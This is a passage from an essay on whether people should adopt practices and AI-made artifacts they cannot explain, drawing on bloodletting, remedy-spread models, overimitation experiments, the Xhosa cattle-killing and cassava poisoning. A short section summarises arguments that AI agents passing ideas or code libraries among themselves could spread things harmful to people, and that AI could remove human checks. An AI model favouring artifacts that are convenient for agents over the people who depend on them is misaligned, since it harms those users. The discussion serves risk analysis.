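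Surgeons use general anaesthesia even though nobody fully understands how it works. This is a decisive objection to a strict rule that understanding must come first, and the position's more careful defenders don't propose one. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, say that doctors may use a treatment that works in clinical trials while researchers continue to look for the explanation. They add that people who use what nobody understands give up some ability to foresee and correct the consequences. This is a sensible reply, but it makes understanding the mechanism a goal to pursue after adoption rather than a condition of adoption.

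Defenders can keep more of their position by insisting on limits and evidence before wide use. Chloroform shows what that would have meant. James Young Simpson introduced it in Edinburgh in November 1847, and within three months a 15-year-old girl, Hannah Greener, died after inhaling it for an operation on her toenail. The London doctor John Snow studied how much anaesthetic vapour air holds at different temperatures, and designed inhalers that let him control the dose. He could make anaesthesia safer without knowing why it works. If doctors had waited for this kind of knowledge, they would still have adopted chloroform, but later, and the delay might have done patients little harm because ether was already available.

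Patients still died under chloroform for decades. In 1911 Goodman Levy showed in animal experiments that light doses could set off a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Explaining how chloroform kills mattered more for patients' safety than explaining how it causes sleep. A user who can investigate only one mechanism should perhaps choose the one behind the worst failure.

Anaesthesia is also an unusually forgiving case, because its effect wears off when the drug stops. The argument for requiring a known mechanism is stronger when people can't undo the result, or when the harm would take longer to appear than any trial lasts.

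### Recording what nobody can explain

Heidari and Mohseni assume for the sake of argument that AI systems are better than people at the core tasks of research. They think people should still do science, because one of its aims is a shared understanding that each generation passes on to the next. They call a finding *verified* when it has passed a check the field accepts, such as a replication or a formal proof, and *understood* when people in the field can also explain it, defend it and argue against it.

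They propose four rules for managing the gap. Anyone who reports an AI-found result should state whether any human can explain why it holds. Anyone whose argument depends on an unexplained result should say so. Funders should pay for explanation as research in its own right, and universities should give credit for it. Researchers should first try to explain the results whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse, those that many other results depend on, and those that bear on society's choices about what to pursue.

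The rule about dependence would soon matter in work on prime numbers. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard estimate of how many primes there are up to x is off by less than √x · ln x / (8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. Mathematicians can now use this bound without assuming the hypothesis. They understand Schoenfeld's argument, but anyone who uses his bound should note that it depends on a theorem whose proof nobody can explain. Without such notes, unexplained results would spread through the literature and look like ordinary ones.

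Labels are easy to add and, unlike a ban, keep nothing out of use. They are also easier to check than rules about how researchers may use AI, because a colleague can question a researcher who claims to understand a result but can't see what that researcher did in private. But a yes-or-no label would fit many results badly. Mathematicians can partly explain the 48-multiplication method, for example, so the four grades in Barrett and colleagues' register, which run from no grasp to full grasp, would describe it better.

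The priorities can also conflict. An error in the Riemann proof would undermine many theorems but probably hurt nobody, while an unexplained drug could injure thousands of people even if no other results depend on it. Heidari and Mohseni don't rank these priorities, but they concede that explaining things that already work takes money away from finding new ones.

The proposal would let researchers skip the work of understanding altogether in an emergency, for example if faster results would save many lives. The stakes would have to be exceptional, the researchers would have to disclose what they had skipped, and the results would go to the front of the queue for later explanation. The people affected, or their representatives, would also have to approve the exception democratically. Their approval may be hard to get in an emergency unless they have already agreed on what counts as one.

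## Does survival show that a practice is safe?

European doctors bled their patients for more than 2,000 years. They did it for pneumonia, cancer, asthma, indigestion and nosebleeds, and in nearly every case it did no good or weakened someone who was already ill. Long use therefore doesn't prove that a practice is safe. The case for copying old practices also needs the premise that people tended to drop the bad ones.

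Long-used medical treatments have often been unsafe or ineffective. *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) reports that Malaysian authorities rejected 37% of nearly 25,000 applications to register traditional medicines, on grounds of safety or ineffectiveness. But some old remedies are excellent, as *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) points out. Healers in West Africa used smallpox scabs to give people a mild infection that made them immune, and the malaria drug artemisinin comes from ancient Chinese medicine. Bloodletting is also an old treatment, so age alone doesn't show that a remedy is safe or effective.

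### When most people get better anyway

Suppose 80% of patients recover from an illness without treatment. A remedy with no effect will then appear to work 80% of the time. A harmful remedy that prevents one in 20 of those recoveries will still appear to work 76% of the time.

If a healer gave the harmful remedy to 25 patients and left 25 others untreated, the treated group would do at least as well as the untreated group more than 40% of the time. She would need about 1,700 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The remedy would still prevent 40 recoveries for every 1,000 people who took it.

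Even a very harmful practice can be mistaken for a successful one. In 1824 a French sergeant fainted from loss of blood after an opponent stabbed him in the chest. Doctors bled him repeatedly over the following weeks and applied dozens of leeches. He lost about 4.8 litres, not counting what the leeches took, and recovered. His physician concluded that losing so much blood had saved his life.

### Remedies that spread because people stay ill

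Tanaka, Kendal and Laland built a mathematical model of how remedies spread. A sick person tries a remedy, and other sick people who see her using it may take it up. In the simplest version she stops displaying it when she recovers, gives up on it or dies. The average number of people she converts is

c / (r + a + d),

where c is the number she would convert in a full year of illness, and r, a and d are the yearly rates of recovery, abandonment and death. An effective remedy raises r, which cuts the display short. A harmful one lowers r, but it also raises a, because people lose patience with it.

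In their main example c is 12 and the illness lasts two months on average without effective treatment. The formula then gives these results:

| Remedy | Recovery rate per year | Abandonment rate per year | Converts per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halves the speed of recovery | 3 | 9.0 | 1.00 |
| Does nothing | 6 | 2.0 | 1.50 |
| Doubles the speed of recovery | 12 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

A remedy spreads only if each user converts more than one other person on average. The worthless remedy meets this condition, but the one that cures people twice as fast falls just short of it. Even a remedy that averages 1.5 converts per user will die out by chance about two times in three if it starts with one person.

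Tanaka and colleagues chose the abandonment rate so that the worthless remedy would spread the most, so their example shows that this can happen but not how often it does. They also assume that people copy what they see without judging how well it works, and defend this by arguing that an observer can rarely tell whether someone else has the same illness or would have recovered anyway.

Effective remedies usually spread more than ineffective ones if people keep recommending them after recovering, if the illness keeps coming back, or if users quickly drop what fails. Tanaka and colleagues expect traditions about food to be more reliable than traditions about medicine, because hunger returns every day and doesn't go away by itself, so people soon abandon a bad way of getting food. This partly supports Henrich's argument, since his main example, manioc, is a food. But a cook who can tell whether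 manioc has filled her still can't feel it slowly poisoning her.

### Remedies whose failures keep quiet

De Barra, Eriksson and Strimling studied a different distortion, which arises when people with good results talk about them more. They compared Amazon reviews of a book on the Atkins diet with clinical trials of the same diet. People in the trials lost about 7 kg on average over six months, but the reviewers reported losing about 25 kg. At around six months, 64 of 69 reviewers (93%) had lost at least 10 kg, compared with 19 of 71 participants (27%) in the one trial that supplied individual results.

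Some reviewers may have lied or exaggerated, but paid fakes would probably have come in bursts, and the gap stayed about the same size throughout 16 years of reviews. Reviews of herbal and vitamin pills for fertility had a similar bias. Among reviewers who had taken the pills for about a month, 53% reported a pregnancy, compared with 38% of women in the first month of a German study. The reviewers' rate was higher even though many of them had already been trying to conceive for a year, and the German study had excluded couples with known fertility problems.

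De Barra and colleagues prove that for any treatment whose results vary, there can be another that is worse in every respect and still looks better, even when reports on both are biased in their favour in the same way. Suppose three out of four patients improve on treatment A, the fourth stays the same, and all four talk about it. On treatment B three also improve, but the fourth gets worse and keeps quiet. B now has a perfect reputation because it harmed the one patient who would have given a lukewarm report.

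Patients killed by a treatment can't report the harm. De Barra and colleagues suggest that bloodletting killed mainly the weakest patients, so the survivors would have looked healthier to a doctor than the patients he hadn't bled.

### Remedies that simply appeal to people

None of this explains why so many societies thought of bloodletting. In *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015) considered whether it was common because it worked, because prestigious physicians defended it, or because people find the idea naturally attractive. They searched a large database of descriptions of the world's cultures and found bloodletting in 60 of them, on every inhabited continent. Many of these peoples were unrelated, and they used it for different complaints and in different ways. The ancient Greek physicians can't have persuaded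 all of them, and if bloodletting had worked, they would presumably have come to use it for the same complaints.

They then ran three experiments in the United States, where bloodletting is not a usual treatment. Participants passed stories along transmission chains, and the stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common therapies. The versions that lasted best were also the most common worldwide. In the third experiment, a story about an accidental cut could turn into one about bloodletting. This is good evidence that the idea is easy to remember and reinvent, though repeating a story about bloodletting is very different from agreeing to be bled.

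A newer experiment tested whether a bad practice can persist because it appeals to people, even when they see its results. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) put 480 people into 40 chains of four generations, with three people in each generation. Maxime Derex, who worked on the earlier wheel experiment, was one of the researchers. Participants fed nine plants on a screen with blue, yellow and red nutrients, which cost 2, 6 and 10 points. The harvest depended on luck and on how many plants got any nutrients, so the best plan was to give each plant one blue nutrient, for a total of 18 points.

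In half of the chains the plants were grey, and scores rose by about 17 points per generation. In the other half the plants were coloured, and scores did not rise significantly. Many people matched the nutrients to the plants' colours, for example by mixing red and blue for a purple plant, which cost about five times as much as the best plan.

People with coloured plants did pay attention to results. From the second generation on, they chose the highest scorer of the previous generation as their model 78% of the time. But they tried fewer alternatives, and copying the best performer helps only if somebody has tried something better. Noise probably also made better methods harder to recognise, since luck could put the harvest of a fully fed field anywhere between 540 and 900 points, while matching all the colours wasted only 80.

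### When selection does favour safe practices

Selection is best at eliminating harmful practices when the people who choose them also suffer the harm. Doctors who bled their patients weren't harmed by it themselves. For millennia owners have had lame horses burned with hot irons, a treatment called firing. The owner doesn't feel the pain, and the horse, which does, can't abandon the treatment. Tanaka and colleagues report that firing was still common in many countries after trials had found it useless.

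To judge a practice, people also need to compare groups that follow it with groups that don't. Smallpox inoculation allowed this comparison, because an epidemic would soon have shown who was immune. Where every doctor bled pneumonia patients, nobody could see how patients fared without bleeding. In the 1830s the French doctor Pierre Louis counted outcomes in such patients and found that bleeding was no use. Some physicians replied that another man's figures wouldn't make them give up a treatment backed by tradition and their own experience.

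However many people use a practice, selection can't favor better versions of it unless some of them do it differently. A thousand villages that copy one healer's recipe test it many times but learn nothing about the alternatives. Separate communities that try their own versions provide the variation that selection needs.

Finally, a practice must last long enough for harm to appear and for people to respond to it. Bloodletting lasted 2,000 years, but that didn't help because the other conditions were missing. A long record is therefore much better evidence of safety for a household recipe whose cook eats the result than for a treatment that experts give to other people.

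Even when none of these conditions hold, a practice that kills nearly everyone who follows it will disappear along with them. This safeguard rules out only the most extreme harm, so a surviving practice can still be very dangerous.

### When the correction is a catastrophe

The Xhosa people, who live in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa, came close to that limit in 1856–57. They had lost several wars and much of their land to the British when a cattle lung disease arrived from Europe in 1853. It killed perhaps 100,000 of their animals, and many owners lost at least 80% of their herds. In April 1856 a teenage girl called Nongqawuse began telling people that the spirits of the dead had given her a message. The people must kill their cattle, destroy their corn and stop planting, and then the dead would rise and bring new, healthy herds.

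*The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) reports that about 85% of Xhosa men obeyed and killed an estimated 400,000 cattle. About 40,000 people starved to death, at least another 40,000 left home to look for food, and the Cape government gave away almost all the land the Xhosa still had.

Earlier historians had called the movement traditional. Peires calls this misleading, because no Xhosa tradition had ever told people to destroy their basic means of living. The cattle-killing was a new practice that spread through most of a society within months, with no record behind it. It did fit what people already believed about sickness and wrongdoing, and it came when many were losing their cattle anyway. (The historian JJ Klaas argues, in eNCA's *Colonial narratives*, that the real aim was to stop the disease. That would make sense of killing cattle, but not of destroying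 corn.)

The prophecy failed publicly several times without losing all its followers. Peires (1986), in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, lists disappointments in August and November 1856 and in January, February and May 1857. The new cattle were to come only after the last old one had died, so Nongqawuse and her uncle could blame each failure on the minority who refused to kill theirs. Believers treated these households as the reason for the failure, though they might have served as a comparison group. One chief, Feni, held out until April 1857, after four of the five disappointments, and began killing his cattle only when the disease reached his own herd.

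Selection removed the prophecy in the sense that nobody follows it today, but only by ruining the people who believed it. A household could not have tested it by killing a single ox, because its promises depended on every animal being killed. People should be wary of any proposal that can't be tried on a small scale, or whose supporters can always blame its failure on people who didn't join in.

### New, everywhere at once and soon replaced

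An AI-made artifact may meet even fewer of the conditions than bloodletting did. The table assumes that the developer sends the artifact to every user on the same day and replaces it within months.

| Condition | Bloodletting in Europe | AI-made artifact sent to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those who choose it suffer the harm | No, doctors chose and patients suffered | Sometimes, but a developer may lose only customers |
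| People can compare groups | Rarely, until doctors began to count | No, unless some users go without it |
| Many independent trials | Many patients, but few systematic comparisons | Many uses of a single design |
| Enough time | Yes | Only for harm that appears quickly |

The 48-multiplication method is different. It has spread slowly, and anyone who uses it can keep the school method for comparison. These conditions depend mostly on how people release an artifact, which developers can change.

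Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague, worries more generally that AI could remove even the crude safeguard that ended the cattle-killing. Ideas have always needed living people to remember and repeat them, so a belief that destroyed its followers vanished too. Kulveit compares this to a germ, which has trouble spreading if it kills its hosts too fast but can still be deadly to a second species that it infects only occasionally. If AI systems came to pass ideas mainly to one another, an idea could be disastrous for people and still spread.

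*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about economies and states. Both have sometimes treated people terribly, but they depended on human labour and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. The paper warns that this limit could disappear once AI can do the work.

The argument shows that ideas that are very bad for people could survive without the safeguard, but nothing makes such ideas likely to arise, and people who still have money and votes can reject them. The safeguard also never did much to prevent ordinary harm, and bloodletting lasted 2,000 years despite it. Kulveit's worry applies best to artifacts that AI systems choose for themselves. If AI agents decide which software libraries to install, and learn from code that other agents wrote, a library with a hidden flaw could become standard because it is convenient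 for the agents, even though the flaw harms the people who depend on it.

Computers can run in hours the trials that took tradition centuries. The program that evolved NASA's antenna took about ten hours. Real use can supply trials almost as fast. A healer might never see the 3,400 patients she would need to tell a 76% recovery rate from an 80% one. A service with a million uses a day could collect that many results in about five minutes, if it randomly assigned people to two versions and the outcomes were known immediately. Judged as experiments, most traditions were poor, and a well-run trial of a new artifact can provide better evidence than centuries of unrecorded use.

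Building up use quickly helps less when a harm is slow to appear. If a million people use something for one day, they have about 2,700 years of use between them, but none of them has used it for longer than a day. A simulation can cover years of use in less time, but it will reveal a late harm only if somebody has built the cause into it. Frequent replacement makes the problem worse. If a harm takes five years to appear and a new version comes out every six months, developers will have replaced the original about ten times before anyone notices the harm.

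They could leave a random group of users on the old version and follow both groups for years. That would restore the comparison and the time that selection needs, but somebody would have to keep maintaining a product the developer considers obsolete.

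## How accurately people copy steps they cannot explain

Henrich's argument depends on people copying even steps they see no point in. The main evidence that they do comes from overimitation experiments, most of which use a puzzle box with a reward inside.

### A hole that leads nowhere

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, used a box with two holes. The reward lay in a tube behind the front hole, and anyone could get it by opening a small door and reaching in with a tool. A barrier just below the top hole stopped the tool from going further. A demonstrator first moved a bolt aside and poked the tool into the top hole, which achieved nothing, and then took the reward out through the front. She did this with an opaque box and with a clear one, through which a watcher could see the tool hit the barrier.

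Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda watched a demonstration and then tried the boxes themselves. The six that started with the solid box made a median of 59% of their tool insertions in the useless top hole, and this fell to 6% when they moved on to the clear box. The six that started with the clear box had a median of 0%. They mostly kept ignoring the top hole when they got the solid box, apparently because they remembered what they had seen inside the clear one.

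Horner and Whiten then gave the same boxes to 16 children aged three and four at Scottish nurseries, with a sticker as the reward. The children copied the useless steps with both boxes, even though the experimenter left the room before each child's turn. She left because other children, in a pilot, had told her they thought the game was about copying her.

The chimpanzees copied every step when they couldn't see how the box worked and dropped the useless ones when they could, which is roughly what an engineer might advise. The children kept copying the useless steps even when they could see how the box worked.

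### "Silly and extra"

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried hard to stop children from copying useless steps. They first showed 63 children aged three to five how to get toy dinosaurs out of eight familiar containers, adding silly steps such as tapping a jar with a feather, and praised the children for spotting these. The experimenter then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again with a useless step, told the child to get it out "however you want" and left the room.

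In a comparison group of 62 children who had seen no demonstration, few touched the useless mechanisms. Lyons and colleagues compared the groups by the odds of operating the mechanism, which are the chance that a child operates it divided by the chance that she doesn't. After a demonstration, the odds were 147 times as high for one object, 22 times for another and 5 times for the third. For scale, a rise from 10% of children to 94% would multiply the odds by about 140. The children who had been best at spotting silly steps copied as much as the others.

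Perhaps the children thought the experimenter wanted them to copy him. To test this, he told each child that the study was over, then pretended to be in a hurry and asked for help checking whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Copying did not fall significantly with two of the three objects. It fell with the third, but the children still operated the useless mechanism four times as often as the comparison group.

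Finally, Lyons and colleagues warned 29 new children that the adult might do something "silly and extra", and firmly told them to leave it out. These children still copied the extra actions about as often as the first group, but with only 29 children, a moderate drop could have been missed.

The children did not copy every detail. One useless step was to turn a wire basket, and some children saw the adult turn it by an awkward handle. Of those who copied the step, 78% kept what they took to be the step but found an easier grip. This is usually sensible, but if a procedure's safety depended on the awkward grip, that grip could be lost the first time somebody passed the procedure on.

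### Visitors to Edinburgh Zoo

These experiments took place in odd situations, with an adult plainly showing a child something. So for *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) put a transparent puzzle box among the interactive exhibits at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came near, a researcher posing as another visitor slid out the bolts, poked the tool into the useless hole, took a note out through the front, laughed at it and walked off. Nobody asked the visitor to watch or copy.

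Of the 100 visitors who saw this and then got the note out themselves, 84 copied some or all of the useless steps. Of the 121 who got it out without seeing anyone else do it, 18 did any of those steps. The visitors were aged 4 to 62, and adults copied as much as children. All 84 copiers removed the bolts, and 78 of them used the method they had seen, either pushing or dragging.

The researchers recorded each visitor's actions from memory, and they knew what they hoped to find. The comparison group also included people who reached the box before the demonstration began, so assignment was not fully random. But these flaws seem unlikely to account for a gap between 84% and 15%.

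An 84% copying rate is high for a pointless action but rather low for keeping a tradition going. If a step passes down a single line of learners, each with an 84% chance of keeping it, it has about a 42% chance of surviving five handovers and a 17% chance of surviving ten. A community that copies this accurately can preserve the step for long only if learners have several people to copy, or can see that those who keep the step do better.

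### Do copiers think the step works?

Researchers have proposed three main reasons for overimitation:

- *Mistaken causal belief*. Children see an adult do something on purpose and conclude that it must help, even when they can see that it doesn't. Lyons and colleagues favour this view. Whiten and colleagues prefer a looser version, in which people copy everything first and drop what they don't need later.
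- *Following a norm*. Children take the demonstration as the proper way to do it. As Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) explain, they then assume that everyone ought to do it that way and that leaving a step out is a mistake.
- *Affiliation*. Children want to be like the demonstrator or to share an experience with them.

If children copy because they misunderstand the object, those who already know how it works should copy less. Frick, Schleihauf and colleagues (2021), in *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, tested this with 131 nine- and ten-year-olds. The children had a minute to get a sticker out of a bottle, which they could do by bending a pipe cleaner into a hook. Then they watched a video in which somebody added a useless step before making the hook. Among children who had failed, an estimated 73% copied the useless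 step, compared with 51% of those who had succeeded. This supports the causal view, but about half of the children who had just solved the problem on their own still copied a step they knew they could do without. (People who adopt an artifact because they couldn't solve the problem themselves are in the position of the children who failed.)

Copying was also more common when the demonstrator used the pipe cleaner for both steps than when the useless step was winding a string around the bottle. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (Frick, Clément and Gruber, 2017) reports an earlier experiment with French and Serbian children, in which only a third copied the string step, although all of them had already failed at the task.

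There is also good evidence of social motives for copying. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz, 2025) describes an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds saw one adult open a box efficiently and another open it inefficiently. They were more likely to use the inefficient method if the adult who had shown it was in the room. Whiten and colleagues cite several studies in which preschool children protested when a puppet left out useless steps, even if the puppet got the reward.

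In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014), 94 children aged five to eight watched a woman use familiar objects in ways that included useless actions, such as tapping the lid of a plain box twice before opening it. The children then had to get a toy out as quickly as they could. Those who watched her in person copied an average of 2.9 out of five useless actions, compared with 1.2 for those who watched her on video. Afterwards, the children rated each action on a scale from sensible to silly. Children who had copied an action rated it sillier than did children who had not copied it.

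If copiers had believed that tapping the lid helped to open the box, they should have rated it as more sensible. But the difference was only just statistically significant. The children also gave their ratings after their turn, so those who had tapped a lid without effect may have learned that tapping was silly. The gap between live and recorded demonstrations is stronger evidence that the demonstrator's presence matters. Marsh and colleagues suggest that children under five may copy mainly because they misread causes, and that social motives become the main reason as they get older.

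Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, propose that both kinds of explanation are right, but at different moments. At first, children copy anything that looks like part of operating the device, without thinking. Once something makes them think, such as a second way to get the reward, social motives influence whether they keep copying. In their experiment, 61 children of about five saw one adult tear up another's picture and a third adult comfort the victim. Then either the unkind adult or the kind one performed four useless actions while taking a marble out of a box. After the child's turn, the other adult took a marble out without the useless actions. Another 28 children saw no demonstration.

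| Useless action | Did it with no demonstration | Did it after seeing the long method | Did it after also seeing the short method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clapping | 0% | 16% | 11% |
| Tapping the rod on the palm | 0% | 38% | 15% |
| Pushing a lever on the box | 50% | 57% | 34% |
| Pressing a button on the box | 11% | 74% | 48% |

The percentages come from Schleihauf and Hoehl's counts, with both groups of children combined. More than half of the children pushed the lever after the long demonstration, but half of the comparison group, who had seen no demonstration, pushed it too. Most of the pushing was therefore probably play, and the button is much better evidence of copying.

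At first the children copied the unkind adult about as much as the kind one, which is hard to explain if they were trying to make friends. Seeing the short method then cut their useless actions from 46% of the possible total to 27%. Schleihauf and Hoehl's statistical model gives a steeper fall, from 44% to 18%. The fall did not differ significantly between the two groups, so there was only weak evidence for the researchers' prediction that children would stick with the long method more if the kind adult had shown it.

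Whether a strange-looking step survives depends partly on why people copy it. If they copy it because they assume it works, a demonstration that the job can be done without it will persuade many of them to stop. They would be right to stop in the case of the puzzle box, but a cook who sees the same sort of demonstration, when a neighbour makes tasty bread from hastily prepared manioc, would be wrong to start skipping steps.

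### Aka children mostly skipped the useless steps

Some researchers have called overimitation a universal human trait, after finding that San children in southern Africa and Aboriginal children in Australia copied about as much as children in Brisbane. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, objected that these communities had long lived alongside Western society. Berl and Hewlett took a transparent puzzle box to the rainforest of the Central African Republic and tested two neighbouring peoples, the Aka, who hunt and gather, and the Ngandu, who farm. Children aged four to seven watched a man from their own community demonstrate the box.

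Among those who got the reward, 60% of the Aka children skipped every useless step, compared with 15% of the Ngandu children and 11% of the Aka adults. In earlier experiments with such boxes, none of the British children of similar age did so.

These percentages come from only 15 Aka children, 13 Ngandu children and about ten Aka adults. The difference between the two groups of children is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its true size could be much smaller or larger. Berl and Hewlett suggest that upbringing may explain it, since the Aka value personal autonomy and treat people of all ages as equals, while the Ngandu send their children to school and teach them to respect their elders. Status clearly affected the experiment too, because many Aka children declined to take part out of deference when Berl and Hewlett first tried a Ngandu man as their demonstrator.

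Aka children also have to learn a demanding set of hunting and gathering skills, and they apparently do so without copying every pointless movement at age five. This counts against the idea that a society needs indiscriminate copying in early childhood to keep complicated practices going. But Aka adults did copy the pointless movements, so the Aka may start copying later.

### Useless by design

In all of these experiments, the extra steps did nothing because the researchers had built the boxes that way. The results therefore show how readily people copy, but they cannot show whether copying pays. Suppose a step costs c to perform, has a probability p of mattering, and would cause a loss L if it mattered and someone skipped it. Copying it is worthwhile when

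pL > c.

The researchers set p, the chance that a step matters, to zero, so every child who copied lost a few seconds for nothing. Outside the laboratory p is rarely zero, and L, the loss from skipping a step that matters, can be enormous. A ten-minute step with a 1% chance of mattering is worth keeping if L is worse than losing 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. Badly prepared manioc can cause paralysis, which is far worse than losing 17 hours.

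This makes the disposition to copy indiscriminately look reasonable, but it would also lead people to copy practices like bleeding the sick. To find out when indiscriminate copying helps, researchers would need boxes on which some odd-looking steps matter and others don't. Preferably, the harm from skipping a step that matters would appear long after the reward.

### A discovery that started with machines

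Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested something closer to this, a strategy that looks like a mistake and pays off. Their 1,155 participants moved through small networks of linked points, ten moves at a time, and each move gained or lost them points. They could see only the links leading from where they stood. A player who always took the best move on offer could collect up to 200 points each time, for a total of 2,000. A better player would accept three losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400 each, and could then make up to

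7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650 points.

Brinkmann and colleagues expected people to miss a strategy that required early losses, because people dislike such losses. A simple learning program found the strategy after about five minutes of training.

They formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three of the eight first-generation players were copies of such a program, and the other 15 had only human players. From the second generation on, each participant saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one, and watched replays of that player's moves on four networks. Participants knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

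In the human-only populations, one of 600 people discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations with machines, about 90% of the first learners chose to learn from a machine. Nine of these 15 populations kept the strategy in every later generation, and the other six lost it. By the last generation, every participant in all 15 populations had learned through a chain of players that began with a machine.

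Six losses among 15 populations is a lot for only four handovers, especially as learners could see the scores. The nine successes are also less complete than they sound, because Brinkmann and colleagues classified each population by its best players. The average advantage over the human-only populations fell from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to about 229 in the last, although these estimates are too imprecise to establish the exact size of the drop.

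The people who used the strategy were not copying blindly. Every network was new to them, so they couldn't just repeat the moves they had watched. When Brinkmann and colleagues asked them to describe their approach, between 30% and 50% in each generation of the seeded populations wrote that they deliberately accepted losses, though they knew the next generation would not see their descriptions. The builders in the wheel experiment, by contrast, made better wheels without understanding them any better. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), Eisenmann takes the network result to mean that people can gain lasting skills from machine discoveries if they can understand them.

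That condition limits what we can learn about opaque artifacts from the experiment. The strategy "take the losses early" fits in a sentence, but in pilot experiments, strategies that required a long and exact sequence of moves were too hard for people to learn and pass on. An opaque procedure that people must carry out from memory is likely to be more like those. But computers can copy an AI-made program or a list of 48 products exactly, so nobody has to remember it. Copying errors are therefore mainly a danger for things people do themselves, such as cooking, surgery or running a factory line, and for software that people edit by hand.

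Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine discovery will last among people if it is hard for them to find, possible to learn and visibly better. In their computer simulation of the experiment, strategies found by machines could survive when learners copied the best performer, even if people would hardly ever have discovered those strategies themselves. Adding machines did not have this effect when learners copied someone at random, so the strategies survived largely because learners could see who scored best. In the real experiment, the scores also measured everything that mattered, and participants received them immediately. If the high-scoring strategy had caused some harm that the scores left out, people would presumably have copied it just as eagerly.

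### Accepting what nobody has checked

People who use AI systems often have no score to judge them by. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, built an AI system that helps researchers write literature reviews and stops at several stages until a person has approved its work. They surveyed 63 postgraduate students, researchers and professionals who had used it briefly, and 22 (35%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking.

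Islam and colleagues asked people what they would do but didn't observe what they did, so this is weak evidence about behaviour. Some who said they would skip the checks might make them in practice, and others might be less careful than they claimed. The answers still suggest that many people would treat a compulsory approval step as a formality.

They would also get less feedback than the children with the puzzle boxes. A child who pokes a stick into a useless hole may notice that nothing happens, and can leave the step out next time. Someone who approves a fluent summary without comparing it with its sources doesn't find out whether it is right. Islam and colleagues worry that other researchers will assume a published review has been checked, and may build on its mistakes in their own reviews.

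## What happens when an unexplained practice is moved or shortened

People can copy a procedure perfectly and still get a worse result, because the original depended on a condition that nobody thought of as part of the procedure. That condition may be the rest of the diet, a year of normal rain, an impurity or the temperature of a room.

### Cassava without fish

Portuguese traders brought manioc, or cassava, from Brazil to Africa in the 16th century. It survives drought, so it is often the last food left when other crops fail. In the poorest areas that depend on it, some people develop konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs. Konzo strikes healthy people, mostly children and young women, and develops in less than a week, sometimes during a long walk. About two-thirds of people with konzo can still walk without a stick, and about 7% can't walk at all.

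Konzo appears after people have eaten badly processed bitter cassava, and little else, for several weeks. The body uses sulphur from protein to turn cyanide into thiocyanate, which is much less harmful and leaves in the urine. Cassava roots contain very little protein, so someone who lives on them takes in a lot of cyanide and can neutralise less of it than usual. Researchers still don't know exactly what damages the nerves. Nzwalo and Cliff point out in *Konzo* (2011) that no other source of cyanide is known to cause the same damage, so linamarin or another of its breakdown products may be responsible.

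A better diet seems to protect people even when their cassava is poisonous. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* (Banea, Bradbury and colleagues, 2015) describes konzo outbreaks in Mozambique, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). In each case, people of the same ethnic group living only five kilometres away had almost no konzo. Many of them ate fish from the sea or Lake Victoria, or animals from the forest.

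Baguma, Malembaka and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis*, compared 11 young konzo patients in the eastern DRC with schoolchildren from three places, including Idjwi, an island in Lake Kivu with plenty of fish and no reported cases. Urine tests indicated cyanide poisoning in 63% of the Idjwi children, not far below the patients' 82%. But only 26% of the Idjwi children were malnourished, compared with 82% of the patients. The patients were few, and other researchers had measured them after they fell ill, so the paralysis may have caused some of the malnutrition. However, the outbreaks with healthy neighbours also suggest that malnutrition contributes to konzo.

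Banea and colleagues tried to put both causes into a formula. For six villages in the DRC, they estimated the percentage of people with konzo as

K = 0.06T + 0.035M,

where T is the percentage of children with high thiocyanate and M is a measure of malnutrition in affected households. The formula predicts 5.3% for the village of Mutombo, but the true figure was 2.0%. Mutombo was the only one of the six with a health centre and a secure water supply, and Banea and colleagues think these kept people healthier. Six villages are too few to test that, but it suggests that researchers who had listed two conditions may still have missed a third.

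Nobody knows how many people have konzo, because it occurs in remote places and doctors sometimes mistake it for polio. Nzwalo and Cliff counted 6,788 cases in papers published up to 2009, about half of them in the DRC and a third in Mozambique. They also cite unofficial reports of 100,000 cases in the DRC alone in 2000. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* (Chen and Wu, 2024) gives a more recent estimate of 1,066 new cases and 227 deaths a year, based on work for the World Health Organization. This estimate relies on reported cases, so it is probably too low. Zambia has also reported its first cases, making it the seventh affected country, according to *DNA methylation patterns associated with konzo in Sub-Saharan Africa*.

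### Two days' soaking instead of three

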